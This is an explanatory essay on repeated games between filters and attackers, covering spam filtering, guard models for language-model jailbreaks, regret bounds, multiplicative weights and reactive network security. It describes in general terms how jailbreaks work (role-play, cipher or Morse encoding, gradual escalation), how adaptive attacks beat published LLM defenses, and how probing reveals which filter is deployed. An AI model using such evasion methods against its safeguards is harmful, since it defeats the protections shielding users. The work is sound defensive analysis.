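# Repeated games between deployed defenses and attackers: patching, rapid response and no-regret learning

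## The contest between a deployed filter and its attackers

In computer security, a filter is an automatic check that blocks some messages or requests and allows others. Email providers use filters against spam, banks use them against fraudulent payments, and companies that offer language models use them against requests for dangerous help. Attackers trying to get past a filter change what they send once they learn what it stops. In *Adversarial Classification*, Dalvi, Domingos and colleagues (2004) pointed out that essentially all data-mining algorithms assumed that the source of the data does not react to the data miner. They noted that even methods built for data that drift over time did not let the drift depend on the filter.

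Defenders can change too. An email provider sees which spam reached inboxes, adjusts the filter, and waits for spammers to find a way around the adjustment. Even if every new attack works for a while, the defender's position may not be hopeless, because a defender can lose many rounds and still do about as well as the best fixed defense would have done. Whether it does depends on what each side knows and when it learns it.

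### One round

In each round of the contest, the defender deploys a defense, attackers act against it, and the defender learns something about what they did and may then change the defense. A patch, or update, is any change made in response to an observed attack, whether a single new rule or a classifier retrained from scratch.

Spam filtering is an older example of this contest. Cormack's *Email Spam Filtering* (2008) defines a spam filter as an automated tool that recognizes spam to prevent its delivery, and notes that the two sides have exactly opposite aims, because spam works if it evades the filters meant to recognize it. The early filters that Dalvi and colleagues discuss scored a message by how often its words appeared in spam and in ordinary mail. Spammers responded by adding innocent words and breaking up suspicious ones with punctuation. Filter makers patched against those tricks,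 and spammers found others.

A newer kind of deployed filter protects a language model. Developers train language models to refuse harmful requests, and a jailbreak is a prompt or technique that gets a model to produce output its safeguards should have blocked. Kumari's *Explained* describes several common forms: asking the model to play a character who has no rules, disguising the request with odd spellings or a translation, or starting with harmless questions and gradually moving toward the harmful one. Many developers therefore add a guard model, a separate classifier that screens the main model's inputs or outputs. In *Rapid Response*, Peng, Michael and colleagues (2024) placed one such classifier, Llama Guard 2, in front of three language models to check each prompt before the model processed it. When a jailbreak gets past the guard, the developer can collect examples, retrain the guard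 and redeploy it. *DARWIN* (2026) automates both the attacks and the retraining in the laboratory. An attacking program keeps a pool of jailbreak strategies and a table of probabilities for what to try after a failure. The guard trains on the attacks the program produces, and the program then has to find strategies that beat the retrained guard.

A patch that stops only the exact message that provoked it is of very little use. The defender wants to stop an attack family, meaning a set of attacks that share one technique, so that a good patch against one member also stops the others. It is not always obvious which attacks belong to a family. One strategy that Peng and colleagues tested encodes the harmful request. They tried it with a Caesar cipher (each letter shifted along the alphabet) and with numeric character codes, then held back Morse code as an unseen variant. For the defender's purposes,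 Morse code belongs to the same family if a patch made from the other two stops it.

Patches can also cause false positives, which are legitimate messages or requests that the defense blocks. If false positives didn't matter, the defender could simply block everything. Peng and colleagues therefore measured both the attack success rate, which is the share of attack attempts that get through, and the rate at which the patched system refused ordinary users' harmless questions. Attackers are constrained too, since, as Dalvi and colleagues note, a spammer will not alter an email so much that it no longer sells the product.

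### Why the attacker usually moves second

In a Stackelberg game, one player, the leader, commits to a move, and the other, the follower, sees that move before choosing a response. *Dissecting Performative Prediction* (2026), a survey of prediction systems that change what they predict, treats deploying a classifier as the leader's move. The followers are the people being classified, who change their features in response.

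A mail filter examines each message before letting it through, but the rule it applies was chosen earlier, perhaps weeks earlier, and stays in place while attackers study it. Anyone can open a mail account and send test messages to it. Barth, Rubinstein and colleagues (2009), in *A Learning-Based Approach to Reactive Security*, modeled a company defending its network as a game in which the defender picks a defense and then the attacker picks an attack. They reasoned that a defense is not secret in the way a cryptographic key is, so the cautious assumption is that attackers can work it out. Attackers also don't need full knowledge of the defense at the start. Lowd and Meek, in *Adversarial Learning*, gave efficient procedures by which an attacker can learn enough about one common type of filter, the linear classifier, to construct attacks against it, and showed that the procedures work on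 spam data.

Defenses do much worse in practice when the attacker moves second. In *The Attacker Moves Second*, Nasr, Carlini and colleagues (2025) attacked 12 published language model defenses with methods tuned to each one. The attacks succeeded more than 90% of the time against most of the defenses, although the original evaluations of the majority had found success rates near zero. Much of the earlier testing had run generic attack programs without adapting them or replayed fixed lists of old attacks. Almost any defense looks good against a fixed list, because the attacker has moved first and can't respond to the defense.

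### A game with two filters

A small game with two attacks, *a* and *b*, shows how much the order of play matters. Filter A stops only attack *a*, and filter B stops only *b*. Running both filters would block too much legitimate mail, so the defender must choose one. The defender loses 1 when an attack passes and 0 when the filter stops it.

If the attacker can see which filter is deployed, it sends the attack that filter lets through, and the loss is 1 whichever filter the defender deployed.

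Suppose instead that the defender sees the attack before choosing a filter. It deploys the matching one and loses 0. Real defenders occasionally do this by reviewing outputs carefully before releasing them. Peng and colleagues, however, assume that a developer can recognize a jailbroken answer only after sending it, because careful review takes time and money and users want to read the answer as the model writes it.

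In the remaining case, the attacker knows the odds but not which filter was drawn. The defender deploys A with probability *p* and B with probability 1 − *p*. Attack *b* passes when A is up, so it succeeds with probability *p*, and attack *a* succeeds with probability 1 − *p*. The attacker picks the larger of the two, which is always at least 1/2. The defender does best with a fair coin, which makes the two equal and its average loss 1/2. It cannot do better against an attacker who also tosses a fair coin, because that attacker gets past either filter half the time. This 1/2 is the game's minimax value, the smallest average loss the defender can guarantee by randomizing.

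So with the same two filters and the same two attacks, the defender's loss can be 1, 0 or 1/2, depending only on what each side knows. The improvement from 1 to 1/2 may not hold in practice, though. *Game-Theoretic Malware Detection* (2020) separates games in which the follower sees the leader's odds from games, like chess, in which the follower sees the move itself, and according to *LLM-Stackelberg Games* (2025), the second kind is more common in practice. A provider that picks a filter at random on Monday and runs it all week gains almost nothing, because an attacker can find out which filter is running with one test message. To keep the loss at 1/2, the provider has to redraw the filter faster than attackers can probe, for instance separately for every message. Even then, 1/2 is the loss per attempt, so an attacker who needs only one success and can try five times gets through with probability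 31/32.

Suppose that running both filters stops every attack but loses legitimate mail worth *c* per round, while either filter alone loses none. Running both is then worthwhile against an attacker who sees the filter if *c* is below 1, and against an attacker who knows only the odds if *c* is below 1/2. The game's premise that both filters together block "too much" means that *c* is above 1.

### The same game, round after round

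Dalvi and colleagues mostly analyzed one move by each side and only briefly discussed players who keep moving indefinitely. In a repeated game, the defender also has a record of past attacks. The obvious way to use it is to deploy, each round, the filter that would have stopped the last attack, which is what many real patches amount to.

Let this defender start with filter A, and let the attacker simply alternate, starting with *b*:

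| Round | Attack | Filter deployed | Defender's loss | Loss with A throughout | Loss with B throughout |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | *b* | A | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| 2 | *a* | B | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| 3 | *b* | A | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| 4 | *a* | B | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| Total | | | 4 | 2 | 2 |

The defender loses every round, whereas a defender who kept either filter throughout would have lost half. A defender who starts with filter B instead wins round 1 and loses every round after that. The attacker only needs to know how the defender chooses a filter, and never has to look at the filter itself.

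However clever a deterministic rule for choosing between two filters is, it can fail in every round against an attacker who knows it. The textbook *Introduction to Online Convex Optimization* (2019) gives a short proof. The attacker can compute which filter comes next and send the attack it lets through, so the defender loses all *T* rounds of a game of length *T*. Exactly one of the two filters would have failed in each round, so the better one failed at most *T*/2 times. A defender who instead tosses a fresh coin each round loses *T*/2 on average. The standard measure of how well a defender has learned is regret, which compares the defender's losses with those of the best single fixed choice on the same sequence of attacks.

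In each round, the defender in the table must choose a filter before the attacker moves, but it knows what the attacker sent in the previous round. How much this knowledge helps depends on whether the previous attack predicts the next one. Against an attacker who sends *b* every time, the defender loses round 1, switches to filter B, and never loses again. Against an attacker who tosses a coin, the record is useless, and any choice of filter loses half the time. Barth and colleagues use a similar game, in which an attacker picks at random between two equally good ways into a system, to show the limits of every reactive strategy. Against an attacker who alternates, a defender who expects the last attack to be repeated does worse than one who ignores the record.

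Barth and colleagues advise corporate security managers to weigh all previous attacks, giving older ones steadily less weight, rather than overreact to the most recent one. They prove that a defender who does this can, over many rounds, perform nearly as well as the best fixed defense.

### What the optimistic answer needs

The alternating attacker succeeds partly because the defender has to remove one filter to deploy the other. If false positives did little harm, the defender would add B to A after round 1 and neither attack would work again. More generally, if there are *N* attack families and every patch permanently stops a whole family, the defender loses at most *N* rounds however long the game lasts. So one condition for optimism is that attacks run out, or resemble one another enough for old patches to stop new attacks. An attacker with an endless supply of unrelated families wins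 every round by switching to a new one each time, even if the patches are excellent.

The defender must also see attacks in time. In the model of Barth and colleagues, the defender sees each attack at the end of the round. If the defender instead learns of each attack only after ten rounds, an attacker who repeats *b* succeeds ten times instead of once, and can then switch to *a* and succeed ten more times.

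The analysis also assumes that attackers do not plan around the updates. A myopic attacker maximizes its gain in the present round, while a planning attacker also considers how the defender will update. This makes little difference in the two-filter game, because a myopic attacker who can see the filter ends up alternating anyway. In a richer game, a planning attacker could save its best attack for later, or send a weak one to provoke a patch it wants. Peng and colleagues acknowledge that adversaries who learn how a rapid patching system works may be able to design attacks that exploit its peculiarities, and they leave this to further research.

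Finally, the losses have to be survivable. Adding up losses over many rounds makes sense only if there are many rounds, and Barth and colleagues say that reacting is a poor defense against catastrophic attacks because there is no later round in which to apply the lesson. Their example of a loss that a company regrets but survives is stolen credit card numbers. For language models, whether the loss is survivable depends on the jailbreak. The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body that includes OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Microsoft, has drafted a scale for rating jailbreaks. According to Tom's Hardware's *New framework grades AI jailbreaks*, the most important dimension is how much the jailbreak adds to an attacker's abilities. A technique that offers nothing beyond existing tools scores zero on that dimension, and one that gives an attacker roughly the cyber capabilities of a model without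 safeguards scores three, the maximum.

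## What a defender can guarantee over many rounds

Online learning, a branch of learning theory, studies repeated decisions without assuming anything about what comes next. It suits the contest between filters and attackers because the attacker can behave in any way. The defender has *N* filters and plays *T* rounds. In each round it picks a filter, an attack arrives, and the defender then learns the loss each filter would have incurred against that attack, on a scale from 0 (no harm) to 1.

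An email provider can often find out how each of its filters would have done by running the stored message through all of them. A provider that learns only how the deployed filter did has to use some rounds to try the others. Blum and Mansour's *Learning, Regret minimization, and Equilibria* gives a simple method for this case, but its guarantee is weaker, since the excess loss over *T* rounds can grow roughly as *T* to the power 2/3, compared with 1/2 under full information. The loss should also count blocked legitimate mail, because otherwise a filter that blocks everything would look perfect.

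### Total loss, mistake bounds and regret

Write ℓ(*t*) for the defender's loss in round *t*. The total loss is

*L* = ℓ(1) + ℓ(2) + … + ℓ(*T*).

If the defender picks filters at random, ℓ(*t*) is the average loss over that random choice. If the defender doesn't randomize and every loss is 0 or 1, *L* is the number of mistakes, and a mistake bound is an upper limit on *L* that holds however long the game lasts.

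The two-filter game has no mistake bound, because an attacker who tosses a coin beats any defender in half the rounds forever. The most a defender can hope for there is to do about as well as some reasonable alternative. Let *L*ₘᵢₙ be the total loss of the best single filter against the same attacks. The regret is

*R* = *L* − *L*ₘᵢₙ.

When the alternating attacker beat the defender four times in a row, *L* was 4 and *L*ₘᵢₙ was 2, so the regret *R* was 2. A learner is no-regret if *R*/*T* tends to zero as the number of rounds *T* grows, whatever the attacks. *The Economics of No-Regret Learning Algorithms* (Hartline, 2026) calls this vanishing regret, a better name because *R* may keep growing as long as it grows more slowly than *T*.

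Blum and Mansour explain the choice of comparison by imagining someone who sells an algorithm to a client and wants to avoid the embarrassment of hearing later that some simple alternative would have lost much less. Keeping one filter throughout is a simple alternative, unlike switching to exactly the right filter in every round, which they prove no algorithm can come close to matching. In each round, the filter the defender is least likely to deploy has a probability of at most 1/*N*. If the attacker sends something that only this filter stops, the defender loses at least 1 − 1/*N* on average, while someone choosing filters with hindsight loses nothing.

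Regret also treats the attacks as fixed, although a filter kept for 1,000 rounds would have drawn different ones. Policy regret corrects for this.

### When one filter is always right

Suppose the defender knows that one of the *N* filters blocks every attack and passes every legitimate message, but not which one. The halving algorithm finds it with few mistakes. For each message, the defender follows the majority of the filters that have made no mistakes so far. Once it learns whether the message was an attack, it discards every filter that was wrong.

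If the defender makes a mistake, at least half of the remaining filters were wrong, so at least half of them go. After *m* mistakes, at most *N*/2ᵐ filters remain. The perfect filter always remains, so *N*/2ᵐ is at least 1, and therefore

*m* ≤ log₂ *N*.

With 1,024 filters, the defender makes at most 10 mistakes, however many messages arrive, and with about a million filters it makes at most 20. Littlestone and Warmuth (1992), in *The Weighted Majority Algorithm*, trace the scheme to Barzdin and Freivalds, who studied a variation for infinite pools in the early 1970s. For an infinite pool, log₂ *N* gives no useful bound, and a quantity called the Littlestone dimension replaces it.

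The attacker succeeds at most 10 times even if it knows every filter in the pool, the whole record and how the majority will vote on any message. Each success removes at least half of the remaining filters from the pool.

The bound is so small because the defender follows the majority. A defender who deployed just one unrefuted filter at a time could make 1,023 mistakes, if each mistake refuted only that filter. But the majority vote takes a lot of computation, because every message has to pass through every remaining filter. Littlestone and Warmuth note that the number of mistakes grows only with the logarithm of the pool's size, while the computation grows with the size itself, so the method is impractical for many pools of interest.

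### When every filter sometimes fails

Halving fails if every filter makes at least one mistake, because the defender discards a filter after its first mistake. In the two-filter game, attack *b* eliminates filter A and attack *a* eliminates filter B, so the defender has no filters left after two attacks.

Littlestone and Warmuth lower a filter's weight after a mistake instead of discarding the filter. Each of the *N* filters starts with weight 1, and the defender goes with the side that has more total weight. After a mistake, the defender multiplies the weight of each filter that was wrong by a fixed number below 1. If the best filter makes *m* mistakes, this weighted majority makes at most a constant times (log *N* + *m*) mistakes. A second version never lets a weight fall below a certain floor, so a filter that did badly early on can recover quickly. This helps when the best filter changes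 a few times. Over *s* stretches, each with its own good filter, the defender makes at most a constant times the mistakes of whichever filter was good at the time, plus a term of order log *N* for each stretch.

No deterministic rule can guarantee fewer than twice the best filter's *m* mistakes, because a predictable defender can lose all *T* rounds of the two-filter game while the better filter fails in at most *T*/2.

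A larger pool of filters can widen the gap between a defender who must deploy one filter at a time and the best single filter in the pool. Blum and Mansour let the attacker send, in each round, an input that beats only the filter about to be deployed, so the defender loses all *T* rounds. If the pool has *N* filters, at least one of them was deployed at most *T*/*N* times, and using it in every round against the same attacks would have led to at most *T*/*N* losses. With ten filters and 1,000 rounds, the defender loses 1,000 times, while that filter would have lost at most 100 times.

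Deploying the filter with the best overall record, a rule known as follow the leader, can fail as badly as patching against the last attack. Hartline notes that the rule is optimal if every round's attack comes independently from the same unknown distribution, but an attacker who reacts to the defender can beat it every round. Suppose the defender breaks ties in favor of filter A. The attacker sends *b*, which puts B in the lead, and then sends *a*, which levels the records and puts A back in place. The attacker can repeat these two attacks indefinitely, and the defender loses every round.

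### Multiplicative weights

The way out is to use the weights as odds. Littlestone and Warmuth gave a randomized version of their algorithm, and Freund and Schapire (1996), in *Game Theory, On-line Prediction and Boosting*, adapted it to repeated games, with a fuller treatment in *Adaptive Game Playing Using Multiplicative Weights* (1999). For a defender with *N* filters it works like this:

1. Give every filter a weight of 1.
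2. Draw a filter at random, with each filter's probability equal to its weight divided by the total weight, and deploy it for the round.
3. When the attack is known, work out the loss ℓ that each filter would have suffered, and multiply that filter's weight by e^(−ηℓ). Filters that would have stopped the attack keep their weight.
4. Go back to step 2.

The learning rate η (eta) sets how strongly the defender reacts to a single failure. If η is very large, the defender reacts so strongly to each attack that it becomes almost predictable, and if η is tiny, it hardly learns. The best setting for a game of known length is η = √(8 ln *N* / *T*), where ln is the natural logarithm. With *N* = 2 filters and *T* = 1,000 rounds, η is about 0.074, so a filter loses about 7% of its weight each time it would have failed.

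With this setting, the defender's expected total loss satisfies

*L* ≤ *L*ₘᵢₙ + √(*T* ln *N* / 2).

*Tight Lower Bounds for Multiplicative Weights Algorithmic Families* (Gravin, Peres and Sivan, 2016) credits this bound to *How to Use Expert Advice* (Cesa-Bianchi, Freund and colleagues, 1997). In the two-filter game, exactly one filter fails in each round, so the better one fails at most 500 times in 1,000 rounds. The square-root term in the bound is 18.6. A defender using multiplicative weights therefore suffers at most about 519 breaches on average, while a predictable defender can suffer 1,000.

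The proof below works like the one for halving, but it tracks total weight instead of the number of surviving filters. It is Blum and Mansour's argument with a sharper inequality (theirs gives a bound of 2√(*T* ln *N*), or about 53 extra breaches).

The total weight starts at *N*. If the defender's expected loss in a round is ℓ(*t*), then a fraction ℓ(*t*) of the weight sits on filters that fail, and the total shrinks accordingly. Hoeffding's lemma, a standard inequality about bounded random quantities, shows that the total gets multiplied by at most e^(−ηℓ(*t*) + η²/8). After *T* rounds, the total is therefore at most *N* · e^(−η*L* + η²*T*/8). On the other side, the best filter alone still has a weight of e^(−η*L*ₘᵢₙ), and the total can't be smaller than one of its parts. Putting the two together and taking logarithms gives

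−η*L*ₘᵢₙ ≤ ln *N* − η*L* + η²*T*/8,

which rearranges to

*L* ≤ *L*ₘᵢₙ + (ln *N*)/η + η*T*/8.

The second term accounts for the extra loss from learning slowly, and the third for the extra loss from overreacting. They are equal when η = √(8 ln *N* / *T*), and their sum is then √(*T* ln *N* / 2). The defender's loss is limited because a large loss would shrink the total weight to almost nothing, which can't happen while one filter is still doing well.

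If the defender doesn't know *T* in advance, it can guess a length, then double the guess and restart whenever the game outlasts the guess. Blum and Mansour note that this increases the regret by only a constant factor.

These are the defender's results against several attackers over 1,000 rounds of the two-filter game. The patching defender starts with filter A and then always deploys the filter that would have stopped the last attack.

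| Attacker | Patching against the last attack | Multiplicative weights (expected) | Best fixed filter |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sends *b* every time | 1 | 10 | 0 |
| Alternates, starting with *b* | 1,000 | 509 | 500 |
| Tosses a coin | 500 | 500 | 487 |
| Alternates for 822 rounds, then sends *b* 178 times | 823 | 428 | 411 |

Against a stubborn attacker, the simple patcher suffers 1 breach and the learner 10. The learner adjusts slowly because the attacker might switch attacks. In return, no attacker can exploit it the way the alternating attacker exploits the patcher.

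In the coin-tossing row, the learner has positive regret even though no defender could have done better. Every defender loses 500 of 1,000 rounds on average against coin tosses, but one of the two attacks usually comes up more often in a given run, and the filter that stops that attack loses fewer than 500. The average gap is about √(*T*/(2π)), or 12.6 rounds, so no algorithm can guarantee a regret below that figure. *Towards Optimal Algorithms for Prediction with Expert Advice* (Gravin, Peres and Sivan, 2014) confirms, with a new derivation of a 1965 result by Cover, that this regret is achievable for two filters in a long game. Multiplicative weights, at 18.6, is therefore slightly worse than the best possible algorithm for two filters, which could reduce breaches by at most about six in 1,000 rounds.

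In the last row, the attacker alternates between attacks for most of the game, then repeats one attack for about *T* to the power 3/4 rounds. The 2016 paper by Gravin and colleagues found this strategy to be the worst case for multiplicative weights. The learner's regret is about 17, close to the maximum of 18.6, but the attacker gets through 428 times, compared with 509 when it simply alternates. An attacker who wants to maximize the learner's regret should therefore play differently from one who wants to do the most damage.

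These figures are averages over the defender's random draws. Littlestone and Warmuth also bound the chance of making far more mistakes than expected, at least when the attacks don't depend on the draws. If the expected number of mistakes is at most 519, the probability of making more than 623 is under one in a thousand.

The usefulness of the bound depends mostly on *T*. The regret per round falls as one over the square root of *T*, so four times as many rounds cut it in half. Over a million rounds with two filters, the extra loss is at most 589 breaches, or 0.06% of rounds. But *T* counts updates, and a provider that retrains its filter once a month gets only twelve a year. For twelve rounds and 1,024 filters, the bound on the regret is 6.4, more than half of the twelve possible breaches. Large regret can be unavoidable when there are few rounds. Blum and Mansour show that if the number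 of rounds is below log₂ *N*, the attacker can make any defender lose half the rounds in expectation, even though some filter in the pool stops every attack.

### Learning without knowing the game

The bound compares the defender with its own best filter. The game's minimax value, *V*, helps show how well the defender does against an attacker in absolute terms. A defender who knows exactly how each filter performs against each attack can compute in advance the probabilities of using each filter that guarantee *V*.

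Suppose the attacker must announce its mix of attacks first, say 70% *a* and 30% *b*. Von Neumann's minimax theorem implies that, whatever the mix, some single filter has an average loss of at most *V* against it.

Now take any sequence of *T* attacks. It contains each attack with some frequency, and those frequencies are a mix. So some single filter would have had a total loss of at most *VT* against this sequence, which means that *L*ₘᵢₙ ≤ *VT*. Since *L* = *L*ₘᵢₙ + *R*, dividing by *T* gives

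*L*/*T* ≤ *V* + *R*/*T*.

Freund and Schapire proved a bound of this kind for multiplicative weights, and Blum and Mansour state it for any algorithm with low regret. In the two-filter game, *V* is 1/2 and *R*/*T* is at most 0.019 after 1,000 rounds.

That game makes the result look less impressive than it is, because anyone can guess that a fair coin is the right answer. Suppose instead that attack *a* does only half as much damage as attack *b*:

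| | Attack *a* | Attack *b* |
|---|---|---|
| Filter A | 0 | 1 |
| Filter B | 1/2 | 0 |

If the defender deploys A with probability *p*, its expected loss is *p* against attack *b* and (1 − *p*)/2 against attack *a*. These are equal at *p* = 1/3, so the value of the game is 1/3. A defender who tosses a fair coin loses 1/2 per round on average to an attacker who keeps sending *b*. A defender who uses multiplicative weights loses at most 333 + 19 = 352 over 1,000 rounds, and it only needs to know what each filter would have lost after each round, without ever seeing the table.

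The defender also can't get its average loss below 1/3 against an attacker who plays optimally. If the attacker sends *b* a third of the time and *a* the rest, filter A loses 1/3 on average and filter B loses half of 2/3, which is also 1/3. Because both filters lose the same amount on average, nothing the defender learns from the record can reduce its loss. Against such an attacker, years of learning bring the defender to the loss it would have had from the first day if it had known the game and chosen between the filters with the best fixed odds.

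Real attackers are often far from perfect, and against them the learner can lose less than a defender who computes the minimax odds and sticks to them. Suppose an attacker in the original two-filter game sends *a* in 700 of 1,000 rounds. The fair coin still loses 500 rounds. Filter A alone would have lost 300, and the learner loses at most 19 more, for a total of 319. Freund and Schapire give this as one reason to learn to play a game rather than solve it in advance. Their other reasons are that the defender may not know the table and that the table may be too big to solve.

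A defender who knows the table but finds it too big to solve directly can run the same algorithm in simulation. Freund and Schapire let the learner play against a simulated opponent who always picks the most damaging reply to the current odds. The average of the learner's odds over the simulated game is a nearly optimal fixed mix. A defender could choose a mix of filters this way, taking the losses from learning in simulation before deployment, but the method works only for attacks already in the table.

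The bound of *V* + *R*/*T* holds against any attacker who doesn't see the draw, even one who plans many rounds ahead. Planning matters when one side's loss isn't exactly the other side's gain. Hartline describes results showing that an opponent can then manipulate many no-regret learners.

### Why low regret is not safety

If a third attack, *c*, gets past both filters and the attacker sends it in every round, the defender loses all 1,000 rounds. Its regret is zero, because using either filter throughout would also have lost all 1,000. If the attacker instead sends *b* every time, the defender suffers only about 10 breaches, but its regret is also about 10, because filter B would have stopped every attack. The defender therefore has lower regret in the first case, even though it loses every round.

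Attack *c* raises the game's value *V* from 1/2 to 1, so the guarantee that the average loss is at most *V* plus a little no longer limits the loss. Learning only chooses among the defender's existing filters, so it can't stop an attack that gets past all of them. This limitation is important for language models because Nasr and colleagues easily got past most of the published defenses they attacked. If a developer used a no-regret algorithm to choose among defenses that each let through nine attacks in ten, about nine attacks in ten would still get through.

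The theory supports adding filters that stop attacks the existing ones miss, because the regret term grows slowly with the size of the pool. Going from two filters to 1,024 raises that term over 1,000 rounds from 19 to 59, so the bound improves if any new filter fails at least 41 fewer times than the better of the original two. A thousand near copies of the same classifier would add 40 breaches to the bound and leave *L*ₘᵢₙ unchanged.

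A real defender would write a new filter rather than keep losing to *c* for 1,000 rounds, and this is what patching usually means in practice. The regret bound doesn't account for new filters, because it compares the defender only with the filters that were in the pool. Whether the defender can write a filter for *c*, and whether the attacker then has another attack *d*, depends on the supply of attacks and can't be settled by any choice of weights.

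### Hidden odds and a visible filter

The guarantee for multiplicative weights holds even against a well-informed attacker. In Freund and Schapire's repeated game, the attacker may choose its move after seeing the defender's probabilities for the current round. Littlestone and Warmuth let the attack depend in any way on what the algorithm did in earlier rounds. But both require the attacker to choose without knowing the result of the current draw. If the attacker knows it, the defender in the two-filter game again loses every round, whatever probabilities it used.

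A public deployment tends to reveal which filter the defender randomly chose. Suppose the defender picks one of the two filters by a fair coin flip and runs it for *k* messages. The attacker's first message succeeds half the time and reveals which filter is running, so the other *k* − 1 messages always succeed. The average loss per message is therefore 1 − 1/(2*k*).

| Messages per draw | Average loss per message |
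|---|---|
| 1 | 0.50 |
| 2 | 0.75 |
| 10 | 0.95 |
| 100 | 0.995 |

Leaving the filter in place for just two messages loses half of the benefit of randomizing. The calculation assumes the attacker can tell whether a message got through, which is easy with a test account and even easier when typing prompts into a chatbot and reading the answers.

If the attacks don't depend on what the filter does, the defender can draw one random number at the start and reuse it in every round. Littlestone and Warmuth show that the bound on expected mistakes still holds. A spammer who mails the same text to a million addresses and never checks what arrived is close to this case. Against an attacker who does check, the defender needs a new draw each round.

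Randomizing can be worse than following a predictable rule if the attacker learns which filter was drawn. Suppose a pool has 1,024 filters, of which one is perfect and each of the others wrongly lets through a single message, a different one for each filter. Littlestone and Warmuth discuss a lazy method, which they credit partly to Maass. The defender draws a filter at random from those not yet refuted, keeps it until it makes a mistake, and then draws again. This is attractive in practice because the defender redeploys only after a breach. If the attacker doesn't know which filter is running, the expected number of mistakes is at most ln *N* for a pool of *N* filters. That is 6.9 here, which is below the limit of 10 that halving guarantees.

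Now suppose the attacker finds out which filter is running each time, perhaps from a leaked configuration. It sends the one message that filter lets through, the defender draws another filter, and this repeats until the defender draws the perfect filter. The perfect filter is equally likely to come up at any point in the sequence, so the expected number of breaches is 1,023/2, or 511.5. The majority vote is completely predictable, but it makes at most one mistake against the same attacker, because each message fools only one filter and the others outvote it until only two remain.

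Whether to randomize depends on how good the pool of filters is and what the attacker can see. If some filter is nearly perfect and the defender can run the whole pool on each message, voting is safer because it has no secret random choice for the attacker to discover. If every filter fails often, voting can fail up to twice as often as the best filter. Randomizing removes most of those extra failures, but only if the defender can redraw its random choice faster than the attacker can probe it.

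The defender can also get around the problem by not drawing at all. In the model of Barth and colleagues, the defender divides a security budget among all the routes into a network, setting the shares with a multiplicative-weights rule. The shares play the same role as a filter's odds, except that they are all in force at once. The bound already allows for an attacker who knows the exact division. This works because the defense is divisible, so spending a third of the budget on a route makes that route a bit more expensive to attack. A filter that must either block a message or let it through can't be divided this way.

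## When reacting to attacks matches planning ahead

Barth and colleagues found that a company that waits for attacks and then reacts loses very little, given enough rounds and two conditions, even compared with a planner who knows the whole system in advance. This contrasts with the conventional view they describe, that a company's head of security should look for weaknesses attackers might exploit in the future, because a company that waits will end up chasing one bug after another.

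### A budget spread over an attack graph

Their model represents a computer system as a graph. Each vertex is a state of the system, such as an attacker controlling the web server, and each edge is a step that takes the attacker from one state to another. An attack is a path that begins at a start vertex, where the attacker has no access yet. Each vertex carries a reward, and the attacker's payoff is the sum of the rewards along the path.

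The defender divides a budget *B* among the edges. Spending on an edge makes it more expensive to use but doesn't block it. The increase depends on the edge's attack surface *w*, which measures how hard the edge is to defend. Barth and colleagues compare this to walling off a hallway, where a wider hallway needs more bricks for a wall of the same height. If the defender puts *d*(*e*) on edge *e*, an attack costs the attacker the sum of *d*(*e*)/*w*(*e*) over the edges on its path.

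The return on attack is the payoff divided by this cost. The defender tries to lower it until attackers turn to something else.

In one of Barth and colleagues' examples, a data center has a web server that faces the internet and a database behind it. The edge to the web server has surface 1 and leads to a reward of 1. The edge from there to the database has surface 1/9, because a database has a simpler interface to protect, and leads to a reward of 9. With a budget of 2, the attacker's returns are:

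| Budget on web server | Budget on database | Return from attacking the web server only | Return from going on to the database |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0 | 0.5 | 5 |
| 0 | 2 | unlimited | 0.56 |
| 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |

The even split is the best plan, and security engineers call it defense in depth. If only one vertex has any reward, the best plan is a perimeter instead. The defender puts the whole budget on the set of edges with the smallest total surface that separates the attacker from that vertex.

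### Shifting the budget toward attacked edges

A planner needs to know the graph and the rewards to find these divisions, but the reactive defender starts out knowing neither. In each round, it divides its budget, and the attacker then picks a path, possibly after seeing the division. The defender then learns the path and the surfaces of its edges. It can't allocate any budget to an edge until an attacker has used it, so the first attack on any edge meets no defense there.

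The defender uses a version of multiplicative weights in which the edges take the place of the filters:

1. Spend nothing in the first round.
2. After each attack, add any newly used edges to a list, and add 1 to the count of every edge on the attacker's path.
3. Give each edge on the list the weight (1 + *x*)^(count/*w*). Here *x* = √(2 ln *n* / *t*), where *n* is the number of edges on the list and *t* is the number of the coming round.
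4. Divide the budget in proportion to the weights.

With 100 edges on the list and 1,000 rounds, *x* is about 0.096, so one more attack raises the weight of an edge with surface 1 by about 10%. Edges with smaller surfaces gain more because the same spending has more effect there.

Suppose two edges, each with surface 1, lead into a system, the budget is 1, and the attacker alternates between them. If the defender always moves the whole budget to the last edge attacked, the attacker never pays anything. Against the learning defender, the attacker pays nothing in the first two rounds, 0.5 in the third, 0.39 in the fourth and 0.5 in the fifth. After that, the cost stays at 0.5 in odd rounds and rises toward 0.5 in even rounds. Over 1,000 rounds the attacker pays about 491, compared with 500 against any fixed division of the budget.

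The algorithm gives old and recent attacks equal weight, so the main theorems don't cover Barth and colleagues' practical advice to discount older attacks. That advice fits better with an extension they mention without proof, in which the planner may also revise its division a fixed number of times.

Their Theorem 1 concerns the attacker's profit, meaning payoff minus cost. For any sequence of *T* attacks and any fixed division of the budget, the attacker's average profit against the reactive defender exceeds its average profit against the fixed division by at most

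*B*√(ln *E* / (2*T*)) + *B*(ln *E* + *m*)/*T*,

where *E* is the number of edges in the graph and *m* is the average of 1/*w* over them. With 100 edges, all surfaces equal to 1, *B* = 1 and 1,000 rounds, the first term is 0.048 and the second 0.006, so the gap is at most about 0.054 per round.

The term with *m* is the extra loss from not knowing the graph. A defender who knew all 100 edges would start with 1/100 of the budget on each, so a first attack on an edge would cost the attacker at most 1/100. The reactive defender doesn't impose that cost on the first attack on each edge, so not knowing the graph adds at most 1 to its loss over the whole game.

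Rewards don't appear in the bound because the theorem compares two defenses against the same attacks. The attacks earn the same rewards either way, so the rewards cancel and only the costs differ. The defender can therefore ignore the rewards. For the same reason, the theorem doesn't limit how much damage the attacks do. It only shows that the attackers' costs are almost as high as they would have been against the best fixed defense.

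### How many rounds it takes

Whether a gap of 0.054 is small depends on how much each attack costs the attacker under the best fixed defense. If every attack has to pass through a single entry edge with surface 1, the planner puts the whole budget there and each attack costs 1, so the gap is about 5% of that cost. If all 100 edges lead directly into the system, the planner can guarantee a cost of only 1/100 per attack. A gap of 0.054 then guarantees nothing, because even a defense that imposed no cost would be within it.

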